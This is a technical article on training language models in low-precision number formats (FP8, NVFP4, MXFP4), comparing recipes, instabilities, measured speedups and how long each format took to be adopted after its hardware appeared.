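DeepSeek writes that FP8 theoretically doubles the speed of the matrix products, but its account of the method gives no measured gain. The published totals allow a rough estimate of the overall speed. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training takes about 250 billion operations per token, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations for 14.8 trillion tokens. Over 2.664 million GPU-hours, that is around 386 trillion operations per second per GPU, or 19% of the H100's rated FP8 peak.

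Peng's team had reached the same rate on H100s with a dense model in BF16. DeepSeek may still have gained from FP8, because a mixture of experts spends far more time on communication than a dense model. DeepSeek reserved 20 of the 132 processor blocks on each GPU for communication, which left the Tensor Cores in those blocks idle. A fair estimate of the gain from FP8 would require training the same model on the same cluster in BF16.

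DeepSeek has also made a broad and a narrow claim to be first. Its technical report says that it validated FP8 training on an extremely large model "for the first time". Zhao and colleagues claim that no earlier open-source large model had used FP8. The broad claim is hard to defend, because Inflection AI had announced Inflection-2 thirteen months earlier and put its training at about 10²⁵ operations, nearly three times DeepSeek-V3's total. The narrow claim looks sound, since Peng's 175-billion-parameter model had never completed pretraining.

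DeepSeek's disclosures matter more to other developers than the order in which labs adopted FP8. DeepSeek published the formats, the group sizes, the failed experiment with square blocks and the flaw in Hopper's adders, and later released its matrix multiplication code as DeepGEMM.

### Disclosed FP8 runs since 2024

At least two other large developers used FP8 in 2025, according to *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* (Su, Kwun and colleagues, 2025). The paper cites Meta as saying that it pretrained its Llama 4 models in FP8 on nearly 32,000 GPUs, which would be about 15 times as many as DeepSeek used. It also reports that the Canadian company Cohere trained its Command A model in FP8 but kept operations such as attention and activation functions in a longer format, much as DeepSeek had done.

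The translation company DeepL moved its existing BF16 code to FP8 on a cluster of 544 H100s, using Transformer Engine with Nvidia's default settings. It described the work in an undated post, *How we built DeepL's next-generation LLMs with FP8 for training and inference*.

DeepL measured training speed in both formats as a share of the H100's BF16 peak. The share rose from 44.6% with BF16 to 67% with FP8, a 50% speedup. On another training setup, DeepL and Nvidia raised performance by a further 25% over 15 months, to 80%. The FP8 peak is twice as high, so 67% and 80% of the BF16 peak are about 34% and 40% of the FP8 peak. The 50% speedup is well above the 28% that Peng's team had measured with the same library on its largest model. The later improvement suggests that tuning accounts for part of the difference.

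DeepL also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three trillion tokens in each format, an unusually long run for a model of that size. The FP8 loss was slightly higher throughout, so FP8 probably did reduce accuracy a little. DeepL argues that the difference is negligible next to the much larger fluctuations between steps, but those fluctuations average out over a long run. In a later test on English and German, DeepL found no loss of quality.

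DeepSeek appears to have stayed with FP8. In April 2026 it released a preview of DeepSeek-V4, which it says it pretrained on more than 32 trillion tokens. The larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters (49 billion active) and the smaller has 284 billion (13 billion active). The model card lists the precision of both base models (the versions before fine-tuning) as "FP8 Mixed", and Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes them as FP8 throughout. The fine-tuned versions store their expert weights in 4 bits.

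These labels describe the files that users download. A developer can train in BF16 and convert the weights to FP8 afterwards, so a checkpoint's format is weaker evidence of training precision than a statement about the training run. But DeepSeek already had a working FP8 framework, so FP8 pretraining is the much more likely explanation.

Despite these runs, BF16 was still the usual choice in 2025. *µnit Scaling* (Narayan, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the typical format for modern language models. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (Hernández-Cano, Schlag and colleagues, 2025) reports that adoption of FP8 remained limited because the gains in speed were disappointing. It attributes this to the overhead of fine-grained scale factors and to other developers keeping attention products in BF16. Both papers propose changing the network to reduce its reliance on scale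 factors.

### Unit scaling

Narayan's team at Databricks tried to eliminate measured scale factors. Their method, a simplified form of Graphcore's unit scaling, keeps weights, activations and gradients at a variance of about 1, so they fit FP8 without rescaling. If activations follow a bell curve with variance 1, E4M3 rounds fewer than one in a thousand to zero, and none will come near its maximum of 448.

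The main tool is a constant that multiplies the output of each linear layer. Each output is a sum of *n* products. If the inputs and weights are independent and have variance 1, each product has variance 1 and the sum has variance *n*, so the constant is 1/√*n*. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, it is 1/64. The constant is known before training starts, so the software never has to read a tensor to find its maximum.

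Two other parts of a Transformer disturb the variance. Attention averages over the tokens so far, and an average of *k* independent values has a variance proportional to 1/*k*, so the values for tokens late in a text come out much smaller than those for early ones. Narayan's team first tried taking the square root of the attention weights, which fixes this for independent values. But real text repeats words, so its values are correlated, and the variance then grew along the text. The team settled on putting a normalisation layer at the end of each block, which resets the size of every token's values regardless of their size after attention.

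Residual connections are the other problem, because each block adds its output to the running total and the variance grows with depth. The method replaces the plain sum with a weighted one, √(1−τ) times the total plus √τ times the block's output, where τ is a constant such as 0.3. The squares of the weights sum to 1, so the variance stays the same.

Narayan's team trained models of four sizes, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. All hidden linear layers ran in FP8, with E5M2 for gradients, while the embeddings and output head stayed in BF16. On 64 H100s, training was 25% to 33% faster than in BF16, but only 1% to 6% faster than Transformer Engine, so dropping the scale factors saved little time. The final training losses are more informative:

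| Parameters | Standard model, BF16 | Standard model, FP8 (Transformer Engine) | Unit scaling, BF16 | Unit scaling, FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 billion | 2.590 | 2.588 | 2.580 | 2.590 |
| 3.0 billion | 2.399 | 2.400 | 2.381 | 2.390 |
| 7.3 billion | 2.228 | 2.231 | 2.216 | 2.226 |
| 13.6 billion | 2.112 | 2.211 | 2.108 | 2.119 |

Standard FP8 training matched BF16 at the three smaller model sizes. At 13.6 billion parameters it had frequent loss spikes and did not converge properly, and changing the weight decay (a setting that pulls weights towards zero) did not help. The unit-scaled model trained stably in FP8 at every size. This is evidence in favour of unit scaling, but Peng's team and DeepL had used Transformer Engine without reporting such trouble, so the failure may have depended on other choices in the Databricks setup.

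Narayan and colleagues describe their FP8 models as equal in quality to the BF16 baselines. That is fair for the standard BF16 models, but their own method reached a loss 0.4% to 0.5% lower in BF16 than in FP8 at every size. In their unit-scaled BF16 runs, going from 7.3 to 13.6 billion parameters, with a proportional increase in tokens, took about 3.5 times the computation and lowered the loss by 4.9%. At that rate, a team would need roughly 13% more computation to make up a gap of 0.5%, and about 6% more to make up DeepSeek's upper limit of 0.25%. This estimate is crude, and the rate probably changes with scale, but it suggests that a loss gap that looks negligible on a chart can offset a noticeable part of a 30% gain in speed.

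### FP8 for every multiplication in the Transformer block

Hernández-Cano's team, at the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, kept Transformer Engine's delayed scaling, which uses one factor per tensor and adds little computation, and redesigned the network to prevent outliers. Their FOG architectures run every matrix multiplication inside the Transformer blocks in FP8, including those in attention. Only the output layer stays in BF16.

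The team started from an existing low-outlier design and fixed it step by step. That design normalises the queries and keys, the vectors whose products set how strongly each token draws on the others, and multiplies them by trainable gains. In FP8 the gains exploded and the run diverged. With the gains frozen at a constant, the run got through the main part of training but diverged when the learning rate began to fall, about 42 billion tokens in. The team traced this to outliers that built up in the last layers, and normalising the output of each block fixed the problem. Narayan's team also arrived at normalisation at the end of the block, from a different starting point.

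Ordinary architectures failed quickly with attention in FP8. None got past 20 billion tokens:

| Architecture | Parameters | Tokens before the loss diverged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 390 million | 0.7 billion |
| Llama 3 | 1.5 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 6.6 billion |
| OLMo 2 | 390 million | 3.3 billion |
| OLMo 2 | 1.5 billion | 15.9 billion |

Larger models trained for longer before diverging, so a short test run could miss the failure. The team therefore looked for earlier warning signs and found one in kurtosis, a statistic that rises when a few activations are far larger than the rest. In one failed run, the kurtosis of the queries, keys and values was abnormal by 3 billion tokens, the size of the gradients began to spike at 12 billion, and the loss diverged at about 15 billion.

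The headline gain is training up to 40% faster than BF16 at 8 billion parameters. Most of this comes from ordinary FP8. The team also timed a Llama model with SmoothSwiGLU, an activation function that other researchers had designed to limit outliers, and with attention still in BF16:

| Model | Precision | Speed at 8 billion parameters, compared with BF16 Llama | Average test score at 1.5 billion parameters |
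|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | BF16 | – | 46.1 |
| Llama with SmoothSwiGLU | FP8, attention in BF16 | +34% | Not reported |
| FOG-max | FP8, attention included | +36% | 47.1 |
| FOG-opt | FP8, attention included | +36% | 46.0 |
| FOG-flash | FP8, attention included | +40% | 44.9 |

Moving attention to FP8 added one to six percentage points to the speedup, and the fastest version did worst on the tests. At 1.5 billion parameters, the change gave no extra speedup. The FOG models were 15% to 18% faster than BF16, and the SmoothSwiGLU model was 18% faster.

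There is good evidence of long-run stability for a small model. The team trained the 1.5-billion-parameter FOG-max on 420 billion tokens, 14 times the usual budget for its size, and saw no sign of divergence. Training of the 8-billion-parameter models stopped at 20 billion tokens, three times the point at which the Llama model of the same size failed. If larger models fail later, 20 billion tokens may be too few to show whether the 8-billion-parameter models are stable.

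### Instability in Harvard's small runs

The most discouraging results for FP8 come from Su's team at Harvard's Kempner Institute. They trained nearly 1,000 language models from scratch, with about 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on up to 35 billion tokens each. They emulated block formats of the kind Nvidia's Blackwell chips support, in which every 32 values share a power-of-two scale factor. They tested two 8-bit formats, E4M3 and E5M2, and two 6-bit formats, in many combinations for weights and activations, in the matrix multiplications of the forward and backward passes.

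The BF16 runs converged, but every combination of short formats had runs that diverged and never recovered, mostly those that trained larger models for longer. The gradients had usually been growing for some time before the loss jumped, so the team suspected a steady bias in the gradients rather than one unlucky step.

They traced much of it to the weights of the normalisation layers, which tend to cluster around 1. The scaling rule rounds the largest value in a block down to a power of two and maps that power to 256, the highest power of two in E4M3. The format's maximum is 448, or 1.75 times 256, so any value more than 1.75 times the chosen power overflows and becomes 448.

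Suppose 32 such weights all lie between 0.90 and 0.99. The largest rounds down to 0.5, so the software multiplies the block by 512. The weights become 461 to 507, all above E4M3's maximum of 448, so each becomes 448. After unscaling, all 32 weights are 0.875, so each is too small and the differences between them are lost.

This explanation is probably incomplete. Anand and Su (2025), in a post that shares the paper's title, report that raising the shared exponent by one, which should prevent the overflow, had no large effect on stability. In a small test network the team built to study the failures, leaving the normalisation weights out of the short format delayed them considerably.

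Timing mattered in that network too. One version failed reliably at around step 5,100. Switching it to FP32 at step 4,500 prevented the failure, but switching at step 5,080 only delayed it, apparently because accumulated errors had already damaged the network irreversibly.

Two changes made the language models stable: using the short formats only in the forward pass, and keeping activations in BF16. With E4M3 weights and BF16 activations, the models matched full BF16. But both changes lose much of the benefit of FP8. If only the forward matrix product, one of three, runs at double speed, the overall speed-up is at most 1.2 times instead of 2. Keeping activations in BF16 leaves only one input of each product in FP8, which would probably rule out the faster arithmetic entirely.

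Differences between the recipes help reconcile Su's results with DeepSeek-V3's 54-day run on 2,048 GPUs, which never needed a rollback. DeepSeek kept its normalisation layers in a longer format, so their weights never entered an FP8 block. It also kept attention out of FP8, and Hernández-Cano's team found that ordinary architectures fail quickly when attention is in FP8. When DeepSeek grouped gradients in square blocks, its own test model also diverged. The Harvard runs were also far smaller, with the largest using about 1/77,000 as many operations as DeepSeek-V3, and they ran in emulation. They are good evidence against converting every multiplication to a block format without changing the network, but weak evidence against recipes like DeepSeek's.

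## 4-bit pretraining on Blackwell GPUs

Blackwell, the GPU generation after Hopper, has hardware support for the block scaling that DeepSeek had to program for itself. It was also Nvidia's first generation with fast circuits for multiplying 4-bit floating-point numbers. Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024 and began shipping it in volume around the end of that year.

Blackwell's Tensor Cores read an 8-bit scale factor with every block of 16 or 32 numbers. They sum the products within a block, multiply that partial sum by the scale factors of both inputs, and add it to a total in higher precision, which comes out in FP32. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* lists the rated speeds for the two Blackwell versions, GB200 and GB300:

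| Format | Values sharing a scale factor | GB200 speed compared with BF16 | GB300 speed compared with BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP8 | 32 | 2× | 2× |
| MXFP6 | 32 | 2× | 2× |
| MXFP4 | 32 | 4× | 6× |
| NVFP4 | 16 | 4× | 6× |

The MX ("microscaling") formats follow an industry standard from the Open Compute Project. The 6-bit format is no faster than the 8-bit one (MXFP8), so a developer who wants more speed has to use 4 bits.

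### Two levels of scale factors

NVFP4's 4-bit values have a layout called E2M1, and the software scales them at two levels:

1. Find the largest absolute value in the whole tensor and calculate a tensor factor, 6 × 448 divided by that value. The 6 is the E2M1 maximum and the 448 is the E4M3 maximum.
2. In each block of 16, divide the largest absolute value by 6 to get the block's scale factor.
3. Multiply the block factor by the tensor factor and round the result to E4M3, the format in which the Tensor Core reads it.
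4. Divide each value by its block's scale factor and round it to the nearest E2M1 number.

Without the tensor factor, the scale factor for a block of gradients around 10⁻⁸ would round to zero in E4M3. Computing the tensor factor requires an extra pass through memory to find the tensor's maximum.

MXFP4 uses the same 4-bit values as NVFP4 but allows only powers of two as scale factors. Suppose a block contains 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.04, and 0.9 is the largest value in the tensor. The ideal factor is 0.9 / 6 = 0.15, which NVFP4 can store exactly in this case. With MXFP4, the factor must be a neighbouring power of two, and Nvidia recommends rounding up, here to 0.25.

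| True value | NVFP4 (factor 0.15) | MXFP4 (factor 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.225 | 0.25 |
| 0.04 | 0.075 | 0 |

Nvidia compared NVFP4 and MXFP4 by training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. Loss was about 1.5% higher than with BF16 when using NVFP4 and 2.5% higher when using MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss as NVFP4.

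### The September 2025 recipe

Nvidia's main test in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* was training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The model combines attention with Mamba layers, which pass information between tokens using less computation than attention. The recipe uses three techniques to limit the damage from 4-bit rounding and keeps the most sensitive layers in BF16.

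Nvidia gives each 16×16 block of weights a single scale factor so that the forward and backward passes use the same quantized weights. A linear layer uses W in the product X W and again in G Wᵀ. The Tensor Cores need blocks that run along the dimension they sum over, which means down the columns of W in the forward pass and along its rows in the backward pass. With 1×16 weight blocks, a weight of 0.1 might be in a column block whose largest weight is 0.3 and a row block whose largest weight is 0.9. Its scale factor would be 0.05 in the forward pass, which stores it exactly, and 0.15 in the backward pass, which rounds it to 0.075. The backward pass would then calculate gradients for a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction. Activations and gradients keep 1×16 blocks, because finer blocks are more accurate and inconsistent activations did less harm than inconsistent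 weights.

Random Hadamard transforms spread outliers across a block. A Hadamard matrix H contains only +1 and −1, and after scaling (by a quarter for a 16×16 matrix) its transpose undoes it, so HᵀH is the identity. Nvidia multiplies both inputs of the weight-gradient product by H, and the transforms cancel:

(H X)ᵀ (H G) = Xᵀ Hᵀ H G = Xᵀ G

The answer is the same except for the rounding, which now acts on numbers with fewer extremes. In a block with one value of 8 and fifteen values of 0.3, the scale factor is 1.33, so each 0.3 becomes 0.225 and rounds to zero. The transform (leaving out the random part) turns the block into one value of 3.125 and fifteen of 1.925. Rounding these to 4 bits and then reversing the transform gives 0.26 for the small values and 8.6 for the outlier. The outlier is less accurate than it was without the transform, but the small values no longer become zero.

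A plain Hadamard transform makes some patterns worse. For example, sixteen equal values would become one value four times as large and fifteen zeros. Flipping signs at random first makes it unlikely that a pattern in the data lines up with the matrix. Nvidia did not transform the inputs of the other two products, because it would have had to transform the weights as well, and the weights would then round differently in the forward and backward passes.

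Stochastic rounding keeps small gradients correct on average, whereas ordinary rounding would always turn them into zero. Nvidia uses it only for gradients because it harmed the forward pass, where the larger error in each value matters more than being correct on average.

Nvidia kept the first two blocks and the final eight in BF16. This was cautious, since training also stayed stable with only the final four blocks in BF16. To check that every part of the recipe was needed, Nvidia continued training the model from 3.43 trillion tokens with a different part removed in each run. The loss got worse in each case.

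In the 10-trillion-token run, the NVFP4 model's loss was less than 1% above that of an FP8 run for most of training. The gap widened to slightly more than 1.5% after the learning rate began to fall. The NVFP4 model averaged 86.88 on mathematics tests and 56.67 on coding tests, compared with 86.20 and 59.52 for the FP8 model. Nvidia suspects that the lower coding average is due to noise, because the score on one of the two coding tests dropped at the last checkpoint.

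The loss gap is harder to dismiss because it is about six times the upper limit DeepSeek reported for the gap between FP8 and BF16, and Nvidia's baseline was already an FP8 model. Nvidia found that switching to BF16 while the learning rate falls closes part of the gap.

### Nemotron 3 Super

Nvidia appears to have released the first large model with a disclosed 4-bit pretraining run. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), published in March, describes a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token. Nvidia pretrained it on 25 trillion tokens with the 2025 recipe.

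| Part of the network | Format |
|---|---|
| Most linear layers, including the experts | NVFP4 |
| Last 15% of the network | BF16 |
| Attention projections | BF16 |
| Projections into and out of the experts' smaller working space | BF16 |
| Extra layers that predict tokens further ahead | BF16 |
| Output projections of the Mamba layers | MXFP8 |
| Embeddings | BF16 |

The Mamba output projections needed 8 bits because too many of their values rounded to zero in NVFP4. The projections around the experts took so little time that speeding them up was not worthwhile.

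During training, Nvidia noticed a growing number of weight gradients that were exactly zero, reaching 7% of the model's parameters by the end. To find out why, it trained a smaller model, Nemotron 3 Nano, on a trillion tokens in both BF16 and NVFP4. The NVFP4 version had about three times as many zero gradients, and switching it back to BF16 returned the count to normal. The BF16 version had many tiny gradients in the same places, which 4-bit rounding had turned into zeros in the NVFP4 version.

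Much of this came from the two-dimensional weight blocks. Some channels in the expert layers had very small weights, and a 16×16 block could include both small channels and large ones. The large weights set the scale factor, so the small ones rounded to zero. Square blocks keep the forward and backward passes consistent, but they store weights more coarsely.

Nvidia then tested whether the last part of training needed more precision. It switched all tensors in a copy of the model to MXFP8 at 19 trillion tokens and trained the copy to 20.6 trillion. The loss improved, but no test score showed a sustained gain, so Nvidia trained the released model with the NVFP4 recipe to the end.

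### Nemotron 3 Ultra

Nvidia followed this in June 2026 with a model more than four times as large. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a mixture of experts with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, pretrained on 20 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, pretraining took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly twice DeepSeek-V3's total. Nvidia kept the last 16 of the model's 108 layers in higher precision, along with the same kinds of projections, prediction layers and embeddings as in Super.

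Nvidia measured the loss gap by taking checkpoints from the main run at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switching every tensor to BF16 and training each copy on another 74 billion tokens. It then compared each copy's loss with the main run's. This avoided training a full second copy in BF16, which would have doubled the compute.

| Branch point | Loss gap over the first 5 billion tokens | Loss gap over the last 5 billion tokens |
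|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion tokens | 0.27% | 0.33% |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.28% | 0.34% |
| 16 trillion tokens | 0.25% | 0.03% |

The gaps average less than 0.4%, well below those on Nvidia's smaller models. But each BF16 branch starts from weights already trained in 4-bit on trillions of tokens, so it inherits any lasting harm from that training. Nvidia's earlier work found that such a switch recovers most of the lost quality, which makes the branches a reasonable proxy for a model trained in BF16 from the start, though the gap to such a model could be larger. Both the branch and the main run were diverging by 16 trillion tokens, so the 0.03% gap at that point is not evidence of better precision.

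Training of Ultra, the largest public 4-bit run, diverged twice. The best-explained failure came from a change outside the 4-bit layers. In the run-up to 8 trillion tokens, Nvidia had tried to cut network traffic by summing the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32. Two extra prediction layers share that output layer, and their losses are each weighted at only 5%. BF16 has so few mantissa bits that their small contributions disappeared from the sum. Training recovered after Nvidia returned to an earlier checkpoint and went back to summing in FP32.

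The divergence at around 16 trillion tokens has no known cause. Switching every tensor to BF16 did not stop it. Nvidia avoided it by going back to 15 trillion tokens and immediately starting to lower the learning rate. It also cut the planned run to 20 trillion tokens. Activations in the early layers had been growing since about 7.5 trillion tokens, with large spikes at around 11 trillion. Tokens had also become more unevenly spread among the experts. The busiest expert in any layer received 4.8 times an even share at the start and about 12 times by 12 trillion tokens.

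The BF16 test makes it unlikely that 4-bit rounding was still driving the failure at 16 trillion tokens, but it can't rule out that rounding caused the problem earlier. In the Harvard group's small test network, switching to FP32 shortly before a failure only delayed it. Switching to BF16 before the activations started to grow, then training past 16 trillion tokens, would have been a better test but would have taken a great deal of compute.

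### The 2026 comparison of recipes

By 2026 several groups had published 4-bit recipes, mostly tested on small models and short runs, and they disagreed about which techniques were essential. Agrusa and colleagues, from Nvidia, the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and Red Hat, ran the main candidates in one code base. They used a dense model with 8 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with about 30 billion, each trained on up to a trillion tokens. Starting from Nvidia's 2025 recipe, they added four changes one after another:

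- one-dimensional weight blocks, with the already rounded weights rounded again along the other dimension for the backward pass
- larger Hadamard transforms (128 values instead of 16) on both backward products, with new random signs throughout training
- MS-EDEN in place of stochastic rounding for gradients, plus a choice of scale factors, called Four Over Six, for the other backward tensors
- Four Over Six for the forward pass too.

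MS-EDEN combines a random rotation with a small correction to each block's scale, so that errors average out as they do under stochastic rounding but are smaller on each step. Four Over Six reduces the error caused by the wide gap between the two largest E2M1 values, 4 and 6. For each block, the software tries mapping the largest value to 6 and to 4, and keeps whichever gives the smaller error. If a block's largest value is 0.9 and another is 0.75, mapping 0.9 to 6 turns 0.75 into 5, which NVFP4 does not have, and rounding it gives an error of 0.15. Mapping 0.9 to 4 stores 0.75 as 0.675, which is half the error.

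Each change lowered the loss. The combined recipe, which the team calls Mosaic NVFP4, finished closer to BF16 on both models:

| Model | Loss gap to BF16, 2025 recipe | Loss gap to BF16, Mosaic | Difference between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, dense | About 1.4% | Just under 1.2% | 0.03% |
| 30 billion parameters, mixture of experts | About 1.2% | About 0.8% | 0.06% |

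The improvement is far larger than the variation between runs, so it is real. It hardly showed in test scores, where most differences between the recipes were within the noise. The gaps are several times larger than Ultra's 0.3%. Unlike Ultra, these models had a separately trained BF16 baseline, so the method of comparison, rather than scale, may explain some of the difference.

The most useful finding for other developers is that tests of 4-bit recipes need to be long. The ranking of the recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. When the team put every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model into 4 bits, training diverged after 300 billion tokens, only 1.5% of the number used to train Ultra, even with the best recipe. Earlier work had trained small models on short runs with no layers in higher precision. A laboratory that relied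 on such a test might not discover the divergence until it had committed to a large run.

*Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports an exception. Its developers trained a 4-billion-parameter model in NVFP4 for about 4.5 trillion tokens without exempting the first or last layers, then switched to BF16 while the learning rate fell. The model is a normalised variant of GPT, which may explain why training was stable. The teams at Databricks and in Switzerland had also found that extra normalisation stabilised FP8 training.

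### Measured speed

Nvidia's published speed figures come from a vendor with an interest in selling the chips, and it tuned the software itself. An undated post by NVIDIA gives these results for training on B200s, the GPUs inside the GB200:

| Format | Micro-batch | Trillion operations per second per GPU | Speed compared with BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2 | 1,165 | – |
| FP8, one factor per tensor | 2 | 1,547 | 1.33× |
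| MXFP8 | 2 | 1,540 | 1.32× |
| NVFP4, last four layers in BF16 | 4 | 1,850 | 1.59× |

NVFP4 was 20% faster than MXFP8, although it is rated at twice the speed. The shorter format leaves memory for a larger micro-batch, which accounts for part of the 1.59× speedup, as it did for part of FP8-LM's 75% gain.

The gain is far below 4× because a training run seems to spend only about half its time on the multiplications that the new formats accelerate. If a share *f* of BF16 training time speeds up fourfold and the rest does not change, the new run takes 1 − *f* + *f*/4 of the old time, so a 1.59× gain implies that *f* is about 0.49. The same calculation for MXFP8, with a twofold speed-up, gives 0.48. At that share, the GB300's sixfold rate would give about 1.7×, and even infinitely fast multiplication would not quite double the speed.

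*Dory1.0-4B* reports a smaller end-to-end gain, about 20% over BF16.

The loss gap also offsets some of the speed-up. In Nvidia's comparison of formats, closing a gap of about one percentage point took 36% more tokens. At that rate, closing Mosaic's 0.8% gap on the larger model would take about 28% more tokens and reduce a 1.59× speed-up to about 1.24×. The 1.2% gap on the 8-billion-parameter model would leave only 1.1×, while a 0.3% gap, as in Ultra, would leave about 1.45×. These estimates are rough, and a developer who cares more about test scores than loss might not need any extra tokens. But they show that whether 4-bit training is worthwhile depends more on the loss gap than on the chip's rated speed.

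### Other chip makers and developers

Evidence from outside Nvidia comes from much smaller experiments. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 20-billion-parameter mixture of experts at AMD on a standard industry benchmark, which ends when the model reaches a set loss. The team simulated MXFP4 on MI300X chips, which cannot multiply 4-bit numbers directly, so the study has no speed results.

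AMD's main addition to the Nvidia recipe deals with rounded weights that oscillate between two values. If a scaled master weight is close to 0.25, the boundary between rounding to 0 and rounding to 0.5, a tiny update can flip the rounded weight from one to the other, and the next update can flip it back. Every 200 steps, AMD's software compares how far each rounded weight and its master weight have moved. If the rounded weight has moved more than four times as far, the software sets the master weight to the rounded value.

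With this fix, the loss gap to BF16 halved to 0.2%, and the model needed 5% more steps than BF16 to reach the benchmark's target, down from 20% more. But the run covered only about 2 billion tokens. Judging by Agrusa's results, that is far too few to show which recipe would work best in a real pretraining run.

AMD's newer chips have 4-bit circuits. *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026) cites the company's MI355X. Huawei's Ascend chips have their own 4-bit format, HiFloat4, and the references of *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) include work on pretraining with it. Laboratories that do not publish their training formats may have gone further than any of these experiments.

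DeepSeek-V4 is easy to mistake for a 4-bit pretraining run, because DeepSeek released the fine-tuned versions with their expert weights in 4 bits. It produced these with quantisation-aware training, which teaches a model to work well after rounding:

1. Round the FP32 master weights of the experts to MXFP4.
2. Convert the rounded weights to FP8 and run the matrix multiplications in FP8.
3. Calculate the gradients as if the rounding had not happened, and apply them to the master weights.

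Converting from MXFP4 to FP8 loses nothing. An MXFP4 weight is a number with one mantissa bit times a power of two, such as 3 × 2⁻⁴ = 0.1875, which E4M3 can store exactly. But because the multiplications run in FP8, this kind of training doesn't benefit from the fourfold speed of Blackwell's 4-bit circuits. The benefit comes when the model is in use, because 4-bit weights take half the memory of 8-bit ones. LMSYS (2026), the group behind the SGLang software for running models, describes V4's 4-bit experts as a feature for efficient serving. DeepSeek's paper on V4 also reports 4-bit arithmetic in the indexer, a component that chooses which earlier parts of a text each token attends to. This speeds up attention over very long texts.

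### The four dates for 4-bit training

| Event | Date | Months after the announcement | Months after volume shipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware shipping | Around the end of 2024 | About 9 | 0 |
| Usable software | By September 2025 (Transformer Engine) | 18 | About 9 |
| First large public training run | March 2026 (Nemotron 3 Super) | 24 | About 15 |
| Half of known models | Not reached | | |

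Software support can be dated to September 2025, when Nvidia's recipe described NVFP4 training on Blackwell as fully supported after a recent update to Transformer Engine. Counting the recipe's 12-billion-parameter test would make the first run six months earlier, but a model of that size was no longer large by 2025. Nvidia made the chip, the library and the model, so the 15-month lag to Nemotron 3 Super is probably shorter than an outside laboratory could have managed.

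## How long the lags were and what caused them

The first large public training run in each format came 13 to 29 months after the hardware. The lag to usable software ranged from under three months for FP8 to 17 months for BF16 on Nvidia GPUs. Each lag in the table starts at the hardware date in its row. For FP16 that is the V100's date, and starting from the P100's would add 13 months.

| Format and chips | Hardware | Usable software | First large public run | Half of known models |
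|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16, Nvidia GPUs | July 2017 (V100) | Mid-2018: about 11 months | September 2019 (Megatron-LM): 26 months | Missing: no calendar date |
| BF16, Google TPUs | May 2017 (TPU v2, announced) | By April 2018: at most 11 months | October 2019 (T5): 29 months | Missing: no separate figure for TPUs |
| BF16, Nvidia GPUs | May 2020 (A100, announced) | October 2021: 17 months | October 2021 (MT-NLG): 17 months | Missing: no calendar date |
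| FP8, Nvidia GPUs | October 2022 (H100) | By the end of 2022: at most about 3 months | November 2023 (Inflection-2): 13 months | Missing: still emerging in May 2025 |
| NVFP4, Nvidia GPUs | Around the end of 2024 (Blackwell) | By September 2025: about 9 months | March 2026 (Nemotron 3 Super): about 15 months | Not reached |

### Different dates, different trends

In the first-run column, the lag on Nvidia's chips falls from 26 months for FP16 to about 15 for NVFP4. This apparent decline depends on whether the count starts at the announcement or at the first shipments, and whether it ends at the earliest claimed run or at the first one whose developers described their use of the format in detail.

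| Months from … to … | FP16 | BF16 on GPUs | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping to earliest large run | 26 | 17 | 13 | 15 |
| Shipping to first well-documented large run | 26 | 26 (BLOOM) | 26 (DeepSeek-V3) | 15 |
| Announcement to earliest large run | 28 | 17 | 20 | 24 |
| Announcement to first well-documented large run | 28 | 26 | 33 | 24 |

In the first row, the lag falls and then levels off. In the second, it is 26 months for all three formats before NVFP4, though the exact tie is partly luck because several of the dates could be off by a month or more. In the third, it has grown with each format since BF16. Four formats, with rows that disagree this much, are not enough evidence to establish that lags are getting shorter.

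Other reasonable starting points also change the lags. Lemieux and Overton (2026), in *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point*, date Nvidia's 8-bit circuits to 2023 and its 4-bit circuits to 2025, the year after each was announced. Measured from January of those years, the lags to Inflection-2 and Nemotron 3 Super are 10 and 14 months. They also note that 16-bit floating point appeared in graphics hardware in the mid-1990s, and that Nvidia dropped it around 2003 before bringing it back in the P100's generation. Counting from the 1990s would make the lag misleadingly long, because nobody then needed the format for training.

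The table also leaves out formats that never caught on. Nvidia's A100 introduced both BF16 and tensorfloat32, a 19-bit format with BF16's exponent and FP16's mantissa. Lemieux and Overton doubt that tensorfloat32's three extra bits are worth much and note that it saves no memory compared with FP32. Blackwell's 6-bit formats run no faster than its 8-bit format. Anyone who uses past lags to forecast a new format's lag is assuming that the format will be adopted.

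### Epoch AI's adoption survey

An Epoch AI survey published on 28 May 2025 appears to be the only broad count of training formats. It identified the format of 272 of 837 notable models. A script searched the models' technical reports and code for terms such as "fp16" and "torch.amp" and kept 3,000 characters on either side of each match. OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 extracted evidence from these passages and, in a second pass, gave each model a single label. Where a report and a repository disagreed, the script gave priority to the report, because developers may change their code after a release.

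Of the 272 models, 112 were open source. Epoch AI checked 194 labels by hand and found 8 errors, or about 4%. It also ran the analysis on a larger set of more than 1,500 models, identified the format of 570 of them, and saw very similar trends.

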